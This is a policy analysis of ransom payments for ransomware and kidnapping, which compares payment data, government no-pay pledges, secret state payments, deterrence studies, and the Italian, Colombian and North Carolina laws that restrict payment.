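Three companies publish figures on payments, and each covers a different part of the problem. Coveware negotiates with gangs for victims and records what its clients do. Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments to wallets that it links to criminals. Sophos asks organisations what happened to them. The table gives Coveware's lowest and highest quarterly rates for each year and lists Sophos's figures by the year of the report.

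| Year | Coveware clients who paid | Victims who paid, Chainalysis | Total paid, Chainalysis | Victims with encrypted data who paid, Sophos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 79% | – | 46% |
| 2023 | – | 72% | $1.1 billion | 46% |
| 2024 | 25–36% | 64% | $892 million | 56% |
| 2025 | 20–27% | 29% | $820 million so far | 49% |
| 2026 | 23%, then 19% | – | – | 48% |

Coveware's payment rate for the second quarter of 2026 was 19%, the lowest it has recorded. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), published by Coveware's owner, the data-backup company Veeam, includes the quarterly series and cautions that the cases are "not a representative market sample". Victims that restore their files without help or pay quietly on the first day never become Coveware clients. Coveware also advises clients to assume from the start that they will not pay, so a falling rate may partly reflect more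 of them taking its advice.

Chainalysis can see payments but not refusals, so to calculate a payment rate it relies on a count of attacks that gangs claim. Gangs can exaggerate, and they may never publicly name a victim that pays at once. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025. If the number of payments had stayed the same, that increase would have cut the rate from 64% to about 43%. The rate fell to 29%, so the number of payments must also have fallen by about a third.

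The total paid has changed much less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports a fall for 2025, but Chainalysis raises its totals as it finds older payments. It raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. It expects the 2025 total to grow from $820 million to about $900 million, which would turn the fall into a slight rise. Fewer victims are paying, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

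Payments show a clearer drop from 2023, when victims paid $1.1 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Governments signed their statement late that year.

Sophos' figures look very different, partly because they leave out some victims. Its 48% covers only those whose data the attackers encrypted, or scrambled so that nobody can read it without a key. They made up 1,214 of the 2,158 organisations in the 2026 survey. Of all the victims, about 27% paid to recover data, which is much closer to the other two companies' figures. The same calculation for the 2024 report gives about 39%. Roughly half of the fall between those years happened because more victims stopped the attack before it encrypted their files, so they had no need to buy a key.

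Over a longer period, Sophos found that victims whose data had been encrypted did not become less willing to pay. In 2020 only 26% of such victims paid. The survey depends on what IT managers remember and will admit, and it covers organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so it leaves out small towns and the largest companies. But it casts doubt on the idea that victims everywhere have become more likely to refuse.

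### Why fewer victims pay

Sophos' results only loosely support the expectation that better backups reduce payments. Among victims whose data was encrypted, the share who used backups fell from 73% in 2022 to 54% in 2025. It then rose 12 percentage points to 66% in 2026, while the share who paid fell by only one point. Victims could report both methods, so some may have restored part of their data and paid for the rest.

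Backups may have had a larger effect by pushing criminals towards stealing files, which happened in 76% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. A victim can test a decryption key as soon as it buys one, but if it pays criminals to delete stolen files, it cannot check that they have done so.

Victims have good reason to doubt gangs' promises to delete stolen data. In February 2024, British police, working with the FBI and others, raided the LockBit gang and found data that it had promised to delete in return for payment. In June 2026, a gang called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market-intelligence company. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second group had samples of it and threatened Klue's customers again. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes both cases and attributes the fall in payments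 to growing doubt about what victims get for their money. Only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when criminals stole data without encrypting it, also a record low.

This is the most convincing of the explanations, because it accounts for the especially low payment rate when victims cannot check what they are buying. The timing fits less well, since Coveware's overall payment rate rose from 28% in the first quarter of 2024 to 36% in the second, just after the police had exposed LockBit. The news may have taken time to influence victims, or Coveware may have had an unusual set of clients that quarter.

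Some victims also pay for promises they have little reason to trust. In the second quarter of 2026, a gang called Silent Ransom stole confidential files from prominent law firms, sometimes by sending people disguised as IT staff into their offices. Several large payments, many from this campaign, raised the average payment in Coveware's data to $1.88 million, though the median was $150,000. Having clients' secrets published could ruin a law firm, so even an unreliable promise of silence may seem worth buying.

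Police action may also have reduced payments by disrupting gangs and damaging their reputations. When Coveware's rate fell to 23% in late 2025, the firm credited law enforcement, cyber defenders and legal specialists, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Sanctions can also reduce payments. In October 2024 the United Kingdom, with the United States and Australia, sanctioned 16 people linked to the gang Evil Corp. A company that pays a sanctioned criminal may break the law, and it often cannot be sure who is behind an attack, so its lawyers have a reason to advise against paying. It is hard to know how many payments this has prevented.

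The criminals have also adapted. Sophos found that the median demand fell from $2 million to $698,000 between its 2024 and 2026 reports. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang attacks many medium-sized companies and generally asks for less, and that its victims pay more often than average. As in Selten's kidnapping game, a low enough price can still make paying the easier choice.

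The pledges probably explain little of the trend. Paganini (2025), in *Ransomware payments hit record low*, describes Coveware's 2025 figure as part of a six-year decline, so the fall began about four years before governments signed their statement. The rate rose in the first half of 2024, soon after they signed it. The decline began around the time of the mayors' resolution, but most of Coveware's clients seem to be businesses, which neither pledge covers. Software, health care, professional services, finance and materials made up 63% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026.

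The promise may still have an indirect effect, since a chief executive may find it easier to explain a refusal to shareholders when governments "strongly discourage anyone" from paying. The initiative's members also share information and help one another respond to attacks, which could reduce payments independently of the promise. To isolate the promise's effect, researchers could compare national agencies in the 46 signatory countries with those in countries that joined the initiative later, both before and after November 2023. They would need governments to disclose every attack and payment, which the signatories never agreed to do.

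## Kidnap pledges, secret payments and the evidence on deterrence

Governments promised one another not to pay kidnappers ten years before they made a similar promise about ransomware. Reporters and UN investigators have since traced ransoms for particular hostages and can often name a likely payer. The governments they name usually deny paying, but these ransoms are still much better documented than ransomware payments.

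### What governments promised

At Lough Erne in Northern Ireland in June 2013, the G8 leaders rejected "the payment of ransoms to terrorists" without specifying who must not pay. In the G7 Information Centre's copy of the text, they only encouraged companies and aid organisations to adopt similar guidelines, so the pledge seems to cover governments' own payments, plus any that UN rules already required them to prevent. It does not mention prisoner releases or other concessions. The leaders also offered to help a member respond to a kidnapping, including with resources for a rescue, but only "as appropriate and feasible". This offer is a kind of inducement to keep the pledge, since a rescue can spare a government the choice between paying and losing the hostage.

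Britain, which had hosted the summit, then drafted a resolution for the UN Security Council. Its ambassador cited an estimate that al-Qaeda affiliates and other Islamist extremist groups had collected at least $105 million in three and a half years, according to UN News' *Security Council urges cooperation to tackle kidnapping for ransom by terrorists* (2014). *Resolution 2133 (2014)* applies to every UN member and covers political concessions as well as ransoms. It "calls upon" states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from either and to secure the hostages' safe release. A government can't always do both, because the kidnappers may refuse to free anyone without a ransom.

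"Calls upon" expresses a request, but an older, narrower rule is binding. The Council had already ordered states to freeze the funds of people and groups on its al-Qaeda sanctions list, and the preamble to Resolution 2133 confirms that this order applies to ransoms. So a state that pays a listed group breaks a legal obligation. When the Council adopted the resolution, Argentina put the hostages' lives first and pointed out that the international convention against hostage-taking "does not necessarily penalize the payment of ransom", according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting.

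The leaders of the G7, which is the G8 without Russia, restated their pledge in Japan in May 2016. A month earlier, the militant group Abu Sayyaf had killed John Ridsdel, the Canadian hostage whose case prompted Canada to declare that it "does not and will not" pay. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pressed the others for the statement. The G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven Ise-Shima Leaders' Declaration* (2016) has the clearest wording of the three texts. The leaders wrote of "our resolve not to pay ransoms to terrorists" and called on all states to do the same. They also promised to review their progress on an action plan against terrorism. But the plan, published as an annex (G7, 2016), has measures on border security and the trade in looted antiquities and none on ransoms, so the promised review did not cover whether anyone had paid a kidnapper.

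None of the three texts penalizes payments or requires anyone to report them. Alan Bell, a security consultant, told VICE News that the 2016 statement was "all smoke and mirrors" and predicted that no country would stick to it or admit to paying.

A government can also keep the pledge while someone else tries to pay. Bob Rae, a Canadian politician and a friend of Ridsdel, told VICE News that the family had been in direct contact with the kidnappers. He said there were also efforts to raise money and that the government was "fully aware of that".

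The word "terrorist" leaves room for exceptions too. In 2014 the United States exchanged Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jenkins (2018) points out that the United States had not designated the Taliban a terrorist group. It could therefore treat the deal as a wartime prisoner exchange, which its no-concessions policy had never covered.

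### Who paid al-Qaeda

In July 2014 The New York Times reported that al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates had taken at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, including $66 million in 2013. According to the Deccan Herald's version of the article, the sources included former hostages, negotiators and officials in ten countries, and thousands of pages of al-Qaeda documents that the reporter, Rukmini Callimachi, had found in Mali. Graphitti News (2014) copied the newspaper's list of payments, which the table below groups by payer.

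| Payer named by the Times | Total, in 2014 dollars | Hostages |
|---|---|---|
| A French company controlled by the state | $58.1 million | 5 French, 1 Togolese, 1 Malagasy |
| Qatar and Oman | $20.4 million | 2 Finnish, 1 Austrian, 1 Swiss |
| Switzerland | $12.4 million | 2 Swiss, 1 German |
| Spain | $11.0 million | 5 Spanish |
| Austria | $3.2 million | 2 Austrian |
| Not determined | $21.4 million | 3 French, 2 Spanish, 2 Canadian, 1 Italian |

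These payments come to $126.5 million for 29 hostages, or about $4.4 million each. The Times wrote that European governments made the payments "almost exclusively", but its list attributes only $26.6 million directly to them, about a fifth of the total. The newspaper's description comes close to fitting only if the French company's money is counted as the French government's and the Gulf states were acting for European ones. The total is also uncertain, because US Treasury figures add up to about $165 million over the same period.

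The foreign ministries of Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland all denied paying, but other evidence supports parts of the list. A Western official told the Los Angeles Times that France had paid for three hostages in Yemen (*Al Qaeda group is operating on ransom money from the West*, 2013). Two Yemenis who knew about the case put the ransom at $9 million, close to the $9.5 million that The New York Times listed without naming a payer.

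In a similar case, Stephen Harper, then Canada's prime minister, denied that the country had paid a ransom for two diplomats whom al-Qaeda had seized. The Globe and Mail reported that a leaked cable showed otherwise, according to VICE News. In a letter that Callimachi found, al-Qaeda's North African branch complained that the commander who held the two men had settled for the "meager sum" of €700,000.

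### How governments hid the payments

In 2003 an Islamist group in the Sahara seized 32 European tourists, most of them German. The kidnappers asked for weapons, and then for the removal of the Algerian government. After one hostage died of dehydration, European officials began to consider a ransom. A German official flew to Mali with €5 million in three suitcases and met the country's president. Pickup trucks then carried the money north to the kidnappers in the desert. Germany recorded the €5 million in its budget as humanitarian aid to Mali, according to six senior diplomats.

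Callimachi told PBS that European governments often disguised ransoms as aid. According to Newser's summary of her investigation, Swiss lawmakers added a line for humanitarian aid to their budget in 2009, the year al-Qaeda freed a Swiss couple and a German woman.

Governments could also let someone else pay. The money for the two Finns in the table came from Qatar and Oman, so Finland could truthfully say it had paid nothing. The French company gave France a similar defence. Intermediaries made the payments harder to trace, but they reportedly took 10% of each ransom, which gave them a reason to push the price up.

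Secrecy reduces the penalty a government can expect for breaking its promise. Suppose exposure would do $20 million of damage to its standing. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the expected penalty is $1 million, much less than the average ransom in the Times' list.

The kidnappers know what they received. In 2004 an al-Qaeda operative published a guide to kidnapping that praised the negotiation by "our brothers in Algeria". By then other militants knew that Europeans would pay, while German voters had been told about aid to Mali. A hidden ransom can therefore encourage as many future kidnappings as an open one. The pledge then no longer deters kidnappers, and there is no way to punish whoever broke it.

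Governments seem to have faced few consequences even when their payments were exposed. After the Times ranked France as the largest payer in Europe, the French government repeated that "France does not pay ransoms", according to The Local's *France 'world's top payer' of ransoms for hostages* (2014). David Cameron, the British prime minister, had campaigned for the pledge for years. *Out of Line*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, records that he responded to continuing payments that September by reminding NATO leaders of their commitment.

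Voters may not have wanted a stronger response. RUSI cites a poll in which most Britons strongly opposed paying ransoms, but most also said they would pay to free a relative.

### French payments after Lough Erne

Most of the ransoms in the Times' list were paid before the G8 pledge, so they did not breach it. The important exception is the $40.4 million for four French hostages whom al-Qaeda seized in Niger in 2010 and who came home in October 2013, four months after the summit. Le Monde reported a much lower figure of €20 million (about $27 million at the time), but both newspapers reported a very large payment.

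From the list, the French ransom appears to have made up most of what al-Qaeda earned from kidnapping in 2013. Only three of the cases ended that year. The French ransom, the $20.4 million from Qatar and Oman, and the $5.1 million that Spain paid to the Somali group al-Shabab add up to $65.9 million, which matches the newspaper's total of $66 million for the year.

On 21 October 2013 the Los Angeles Times quoted the same Western official as saying that President François Hollande had taken a tougher line than his predecessor and refused to pay. Nine days later the four hostages landed near Paris. The official may have been misinformed, or Hollande may have refused to use government money while the company paid.

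If the company did pay, France could argue that it had kept its promise, since the G8 had only encouraged businesses to refuse. But the UN rule behind the pledge also requires states to prevent indirect payments. A government would struggle to claim it could not have stopped a company it controlled.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) states that France also paid the Islamic State group (ISIS) in 2014, when ISIS was holding a large group of Western hostages in Syria. ISIS released 14 of the 16 hostages from continental Europe, while none of the four Americans survived. RUSI gives an estimate that ISIS raised up to $45 million from kidnapping that year.

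The United States and Britain did refuse to pay ISIS, which killed several of their hostages. But both had refused to pay ransoms long before the G8 pledge in 2013, so their refusal is little evidence of the pledge's effect. Among the members with a reputation for paying, France had the clearest opportunity to change its behaviour, and it seems to have kept paying.

### The Mali ransom of 2025

The largest recent ransom came from outside the G7. In September 2025, militants from Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's branch in West Africa, raided a farm south of Mali's capital, Bamako. Their hostages included a 78-year-old member of Dubai's ruling family. At the end of October, Lewis, Crowe and Bior (2025) reported in *Deal reached to free UAE hostages in Mali, sources say* that there was an agreement to free the hostages. Three sources said the United Arab Emirates was to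 pay roughly $50 million.

Other accounts of the deal differ. ADF Magazine (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, said the ransom was more than $20 million and that Mali had also released dozens of imprisoned militants. According to Insight Threat Intelligence, BBC Monitoring reported that JNIM would get $20 million in arms and ammunition on top of the $50 million, while other sources said the extra $20 million was cash. JNIM had been blocking fuel supplies to Bamako for about two months, and it began to let some tankers through as part of the deal.

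UN investigators who monitor al-Qaeda for the Security Council accepted the higher figure. *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* (Lewis, August 2026) describes their report, which found that most of the money went to JNIM's fighting units across the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Some went to al-Qaeda's North African branch, which passed part of it to the organisation's central leadership and its branch in Yemen. The investigators wrote that the ransom "played a key role in financing the group's offensive across Mali". In April 2026, JNIM and its separatist allies had attacked the capital and several other towns and killed the defence minister.

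The investigators did not explain how they had traced the money, although intelligence services brief them regularly. The ransom would not have started the offensive, since the fuel blockade was already under way when the Emirates reportedly agreed to pay, but it was large enough to matter. Security sources told Lewis that ransoms for foreigners in the region are usually between $4 million and $6 million. If the Emirates paid $50 million, JNIM received about ten times that, or some $6,700 for each of its 7,000 to 8,000 fighters. Even the lower figure of $20 million would be several times the usual price.

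It is less clear whether the payment will lead to more kidnappings. JNIM did not need the extra incentive, because militants in Mali had already abducted 22 to 26 foreigners between May and October 2025, a record for a period of that length. The central Sahel normally has two to four such abductions a year. The ransom might still change whom militants target, since a relative of a Gulf ruler brought in as much money as ten ordinary hostages would.

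The Emirates never joined the G8 or G7 pledge, so paying would not have breached it. But JNIM is on the Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list (UN Security Council, *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, 2026). If the Emirates paid, they broke a binding UN obligation to keep money from the group and ignored the request in Resolution 2133.

No public penalty has followed. The UN report named neither the hostage nor the payer, and the sanctions committee discussed it in private. Three regional sources told Lewis that the Emirates had paid. An Emirati official did not answer questions about the case and said only that the country was unwavering in countering terrorism.

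The G7 could do little about substitution on this scale. Even if all seven members had kept their pledge since 2016, one payment by an outsider would have given al-Qaeda two-fifths as much as the Times had counted over about six years.

### Whether refusing deters kidnappers

The case for all these pledges depends on the claim that ransoms cause more kidnappings. The best statistical evidence for it comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into groups according to how often kidnappers of their citizens won concessions. One group was the United States and Britain, another was the rest of the European Union, and a third, the "concessionaires", was ten countries with a reputation for giving in, including France, Germany, Italy and Canada. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which somebody made a concession:

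| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The researchers then used a statistical model in which each group of countries has an underlying rate of kidnappings that can jump at certain dates. The model estimates those dates from the data, along with how much the rate rises after kidnappers win concessions. From 2001 to 2013, concessions encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period from 1978, the effect was smaller, between 26% and 57%.

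Sandler interpreted the result as roughly one new hostage for each one a government frees by giving in. "You're essentially trading one for one," he said (Horner 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*). He did not expect refusal to keep Americans safe. Since 2001 the United States had suffered more of these kidnappings than any other country, with 84 victims, because militants also take Americans for publicity. He claimed there would have been many more if the United States had paid.

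By contrast, the think tank New America found no clear link between a country's policy on ransoms and the number of its citizens who became hostages. Its list covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. France and Britain have about the same population and opposite reputations on paying ransoms, yet their totals differ by only six.

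Jenkins, who began studying the question for RAND in the early 1970s, also thinks the evidence for deterrence is thin. According to the database he used, kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year, which leaves few cases for detecting a policy's effect. The annual number fell sharply after 2000, when the United States was keeping more closely to its rule. But this is weak evidence of deterrence, because many of the kidnappings in the 1990s took place in Colombia and other Latin American countries, where gangs mainly wanted cash from families and employers and had no reason to care what the US government would pay.

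Other kidnappers may not know about the policy, or may want something that refusal can't deny them, such as a shield against air strikes.

RAND's early research compared three South American countries that suffered waves of political kidnapping. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and later 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Uruguay refused to release anyone, but the kidnappings continued there too. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to foreign companies, which paid ransoms that rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the often brutal destruction of the groups responsible, not to any policy on ransoms.

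He still believes that giving in encourages kidnappers, and finds the evidence for that stronger than the evidence that refusing deters them, though he admits to being "on soft ground". The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, Brazil's concessions could have made kidnapping more attractive even if Uruguay's refusal did nothing to discourage guerrillas who wanted attention.

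### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Brandt and colleagues counted kidnapping incidents by terrorists and followed the rate over time. New America counted people, included the victims of pirates, and compared countries' totals. A single raid on a bus could add 20 hostages to a country's total in New America's list but only one incident to Brandt and colleagues' count.

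Both could be right. Suppose militants kidnap 100 Westerners a year, including 20 French and 20 British citizens. France begins to pay ransoms, and the militants use the money to hire more men. They still seize whichever foreigners they can find, so the next year they take 150 Westerners, including 30 French and 30 British citizens. A study that compares the two countries will find no sign that paying makes a country's own citizens a target, but one that follows the total over time will find that ransoms led to 50% more kidnappings.

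Good evidence suggests that kidnappers often seize whoever is available. In 2003 the Saharan group found two young Austrians because the pair had lit a campfire to cook. Al-Qaeda's affiliates later outsourced abductions to criminals who worked on commission. Jenkins also summarises a 2015 study from the US military academy at West Point, in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found that nationality seemed to influence what happened to hostages but not who was taken. They allowed that ransoms might still help groups to expand their operations.

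Some US officials disagree. David Cohen, then a senior Treasury official, said in 2012 that kidnappers looking for ransoms preferred not to take Americans or Britons. If he was right, a country that refuses to pay protects its own citizens and so has a selfish reason to keep refusing. If kidnappers instead take whoever is available, most of the benefit of refusing goes to other countries.

Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. Britain and France have similar populations but may have sent different numbers of aid workers and engineers to the Sahara. Jenkins suggests that more French citizens may be kidnapped in North Africa simply because more of them are there.

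Secret payments distort both studies. New America relied on public sources, so it would have missed hostages whose governments paid quickly and kept the case out of the news. That would make countries that pay look safer than they are. Brandt and colleagues could have mistaken a concession for a refusal if the ransom was hidden. They recorded concessions in fewer than a quarter of the concessionaires' cases, which seems low for countries that supposedly pay habitually. Their figures for the United States also seem to include concessions by other governments.

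A rise in kidnappings after a ransom is also hard to interpret because a militant group that gains territory can both take more hostages and hold out for better terms. Kidnappings and concessions would then rise together even if neither caused the other. The statistical model can allow for sudden changes in the rate of kidnapping, but it can't easily show whether a ransom caused a group's expansion or resulted from it. The Mali case is ambiguous in the same way, since JNIM was already growing when it received its $50 million.

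### What refusing costs the hostages

The evidence on what happens to hostages is much less divided. In New America's list, kidnappers murdered 41 of the 225 Americans (18%), 14 of the 137 Britons (10%) and about 4% of the other Westerners. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union (not counting Britain) went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans.

Refusing to pay probably explains only part of the difference. The United States and Britain fought wars in Iraq and Afghanistan during these years, and militants sometimes killed American and British citizens for revenge or to attract recruits. But jihadists also regard France as an enemy, and they released French hostages far more often.

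A 2009 case allows a fairer comparison because the same group held all the hostages. Al-Qaeda's North African branch seized Edwin Dyer, a Briton, together with a German woman and a Swiss couple. Britain refused to pay, and the group killed Dyer. It freed the others after receiving a ransom.

These figures help explain why a government might break its pledge. The hostage is a known person with a family, while nobody knows whom a ransom may endanger.

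France tried to get tougher on kidnappers in July 2010, when it raided a camp of al-Qaeda's North African branch to try to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker. The raid failed and the group killed him. President Nicolas Sarkozy called it a "major turning point", after which France would pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages on New America's list who died, 12 died after that raid, including Germaneau.

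New America treats these deaths as a consequence of moving towards a no-concessions policy. But at least five of the 12 hostages, again including Germaneau, died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for attempted or threatened raids. A government can refuse to pay without sending soldiers, so those five deaths are better evidence about the danger of rescues. In the cases New America studied, 20% of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage. The number of French deaths would also have risen if militants had taken more French hostages after 2010, and the comparison doesn't account for that.

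It is also doubtful how far France stopped paying. Both ransoms that the Times attributed to the French company were for people kidnapped in 2010, and the company reportedly paid for the first three in 2011. The $9.5 million for the hostages in Yemen was also paid in 2011. France's tougher policy may therefore have exposed its hostages to more dangerous rescues without convincing kidnappers that they would no longer be paid.

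## Laws and insurers that take the decision away from the victim

Sarkozy announced in 2010 that France would pay fewer ransoms, but French officials were still free to pay the next one. Some governments have tried to remove that freedom by law, either by punishing payment or by blocking access to the money. Insurers limit it through the terms on which they reimburse ransoms.

A gang takes a hostage or locks up a network because it expects to be paid. If it knows the victim can't pay, an attack brings only expense and risk. A law against paying, like a government's promise to refuse, can deter gangs even if some victims get round it, as long as too few pay to make the crime worthwhile.

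This works only if the gang knows about the law, can tell whom it covers and can't get money from anyone else, such as an employer or a foreign government. The law also doesn't help hostages already taken, and may make their situation worse.

### Italy's freeze on families' money

From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, gangs kidnapped hundreds of people in Italy for ransom. The most active was the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south, which seized many of its victims in the richer north and hid them in the Calabrian mountains.

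Italy's Law no. 82 of March 1991 required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close relatives. Until then, each magistrate had decided whether to freeze them. The law also restricted insurance against ransoms. According to *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), it was also meant to end the state's own practice of paying informers and go-betweens to get hostages released.

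The kidnapping of Cesare Casella, a young man from Pavia, shows how a freeze worked before it was compulsory. The 'Ndrangheta took him in January 1988 and asked for eight billion lire, worth about €8 million in 2021. In August the family paid one billion. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, and later used a supposed second payment to ambush the gang and capture one member. Casella escaped by himself after 743 days. Barbieri and Mete write that freezes often destroyed families' trust in the magistrates and led the families to look for other ways to pay.

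A freeze could also change how long a kidnapper holds out. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) models a kidnapper who decides each day whether to take the family's current offer or wait for a better one. Waiting raises the offer, because relatives grow more desperate and have time to sell property, but each day the police may find the kidnapper, or the hostage may escape or die.

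Suppose a family first offers €200,000 and raises its offer by €20,000 a day, while the kidnapper faces a 3% chance each day of losing everything. If he has no other costs, he does best by waiting 23 days and taking €660,000. If a freeze halves the daily increase to €10,000, he settles after 13 days for €330,000. The law would then reduce the ransom and shorten the captivity, even though the family still paid. But a freeze might instead lengthen the captivity if the family takes longer to raise a sum the kidnapper will accept.

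### Whether the freeze worked

Kidnappings in Italy had fallen sharply before the law. Barbieri and Mete count 511 between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 between 1985 and 1994, about ten a year. Their total for 1968 to 2012 is 688, which leaves 75 for the years before 1974 and after 1994. Mazzenzana (2017), in *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*, reprints a 1998 parliamentary report with a count of 37 from January 1968 to August 1971. If the two counts are comparable, at most 38 kidnappings took place from 1995 to 2012, or about two a year.

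In Sardinia, where kidnapping had a longer history, the figures fit the law's timing a little better. Detotto and colleagues' data imply about 47 kidnappings in the 1970s, 38 in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and three in the 2000s, excluding cases in which the hostage died.

But much else changed around 1991. The police had better technology and fewer gangs to watch, and parliament took away prison privileges from kidnappers who refused to cooperate. At Luino, near the Swiss border, officers killed all four members of a gang before it could carry out a planned abduction. The 'Ndrangheta was also making more money from cocaine. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the asset freeze "was not a watershed moment" and give most weight to politics. Television had made kidnapped children and their mothers national figures, and a weak government feared voters' reaction if the kidnappings went on.

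Some kidnappers had stopped without any such law. According to the parliamentary report, Sicilian Mafia leaders banned their members from kidnapping in Sicily because they feared losing local support and attracting the police. They later gave up kidnapping elsewhere too and put the proceeds into drugs.

Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015) take a more favourable view of such laws in *Ransom Kidnapping*. They write that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though it may also affect how long hostages are held and how many die. One would expect this from the incentives, but the national figures can't separate the effect of the freeze from that of the other changes.

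The statistical evidence that the asset freeze shortened kidnappings depends on the choice of model. Detotto and colleagues studied 134 hostages who survived Sardinian kidnappings between 1960 and 2010. In their main model, the freeze had no significant effect on how long hostages were held. When they added a time trend, because kidnappings had been getting longer, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day. This result assumes that the trend would have continued without the law, and only about 17 of the cases came after it.

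They also tested whether the law led to more "express" kidnappings, defined as those lasting four days or less. Gangs might prefer these because they can collect the money before anyone freezes it. The estimated effect was statistically significant but effectively zero (6.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸).

The freeze doesn't seem to have caused more deaths. Barbieri and Mete find that 79 of 654 victims died, and that the death rate changed little over time apart from a brief spike in 1989. Other laws may have had more effect on whether hostages survived. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) find that deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which reduced the extra punishment for also killing the victim. The trend reversed when Italy raised the penalty for murder.

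### Did families hide kidnappings?

Under an asset freeze, a family that reports a kidnapping to the police loses access to its money, so it has a good reason to keep quiet. Detotto and colleagues cite the kidnap negotiator R. P. Wright, who wrote from experience that families responded to freezes by not reporting the crime or by asking friends for the ransom. Barbieri and Mete, however, write that families reported almost all kidnappings, because they found the crime so unacceptable.

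Neither account establishes how much effect the law had. Both databases rely on cases that became known, so they would miss a family that paid within two days and told nobody. Short kidnappings are easier to hide from neighbours and employers than long ones, so any undercount is likely to be worst for the express kidnappings that the law might have encouraged. The true fall in kidnappings after 1991 may therefore have been smaller than the recorded one.

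The state may have evaded its own law too. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that people continued to pay ransoms after 1991, and that officials secretly stayed in contact with the gangs while publicly ruling this out. In September 1998, after kidnappers released the businesswoman Alessandra Sgarella, a politician speaking in the lower house of Italy's parliament accused the state of penalising anyone who broke the asset freeze while bargaining with criminals itself. The accusation isn't proof, but a gang that believed it would have had reason to hold out for the state's money after the family's was frozen.

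### Colombia's ban and the right to save a life

Colombia went further than Italy by making it a crime to pay. Law 40 of January 1993, which followed a public campaign against kidnapping, also outlawed ransom insurance, lengthened prison sentences for kidnappers, and gave the authorities control over victims' property.

In November the Constitutional Court struck down the core of the law in judgment C-542 of 1993. It reasoned that someone who pays to rescue a hostage acts out of necessity, a defence that criminal law had long accepted for people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm. Colombia's constitution also requires citizens to take humanitarian action when another person's life is in danger, so the law had made it a crime to do what the constitution required. The court added that the state could not sacrifice a hostage's life and liberty to the public's interest in keeping money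 from kidnappers, particularly when it had failed to protect the hostage.

The government's argument had some merit, since ransoms paid for guerrillas' weapons and future victims also had a right to life. But the link between one family's payment and a later kidnapping is uncertain, while the danger to the hostage is immediate. The court refused to make the family risk the hostage's life to protect future victims.

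Penalties for paying a ransom have a practical limit as well as a legal one. A penalty deters only if it is worse than what the person hopes to prevent, and few parents would let a child die to avoid prison. A sentence severe enough to frighten them would also give them more reason to keep the kidnapping secret, and judges would have to imprison people whom most of the public pitied. Italy avoided part of this problem by making the money hard to reach beforehand.

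Colombia's law was in force too briefly to show whether it reduced kidnapping. Recorded kidnappings rose from roughly 1,000 in 1993 to more than 3,000 in 2000, but the guerrilla groups were also expanding then. Kidnappings later fell steeply during a military campaign against the guerrillas, when no law banned families from paying.

### North Carolina and Florida

A ban on ransom payments is easier to defend for a city council with a locked computer network than for a hostage's parents. The council usually has more time to think, and the officials who decide are not spending their own money.

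North Carolina became the first American state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms to hackers, in its budget law of November 2021. The ban covers state agencies, cities, counties, public schools and community colleges. If an attacker encrypts their data and offers to decrypt it for a ransom, they may not pay or even communicate with the attacker, and they must consult the state's technology department. The ban on communication rules out secret deals, but it also stops a city from stalling the attacker while it repairs its systems. Because the law describes attackers who encrypt data, it doesn't clearly cover gangs that only steal files and threaten to publish them.

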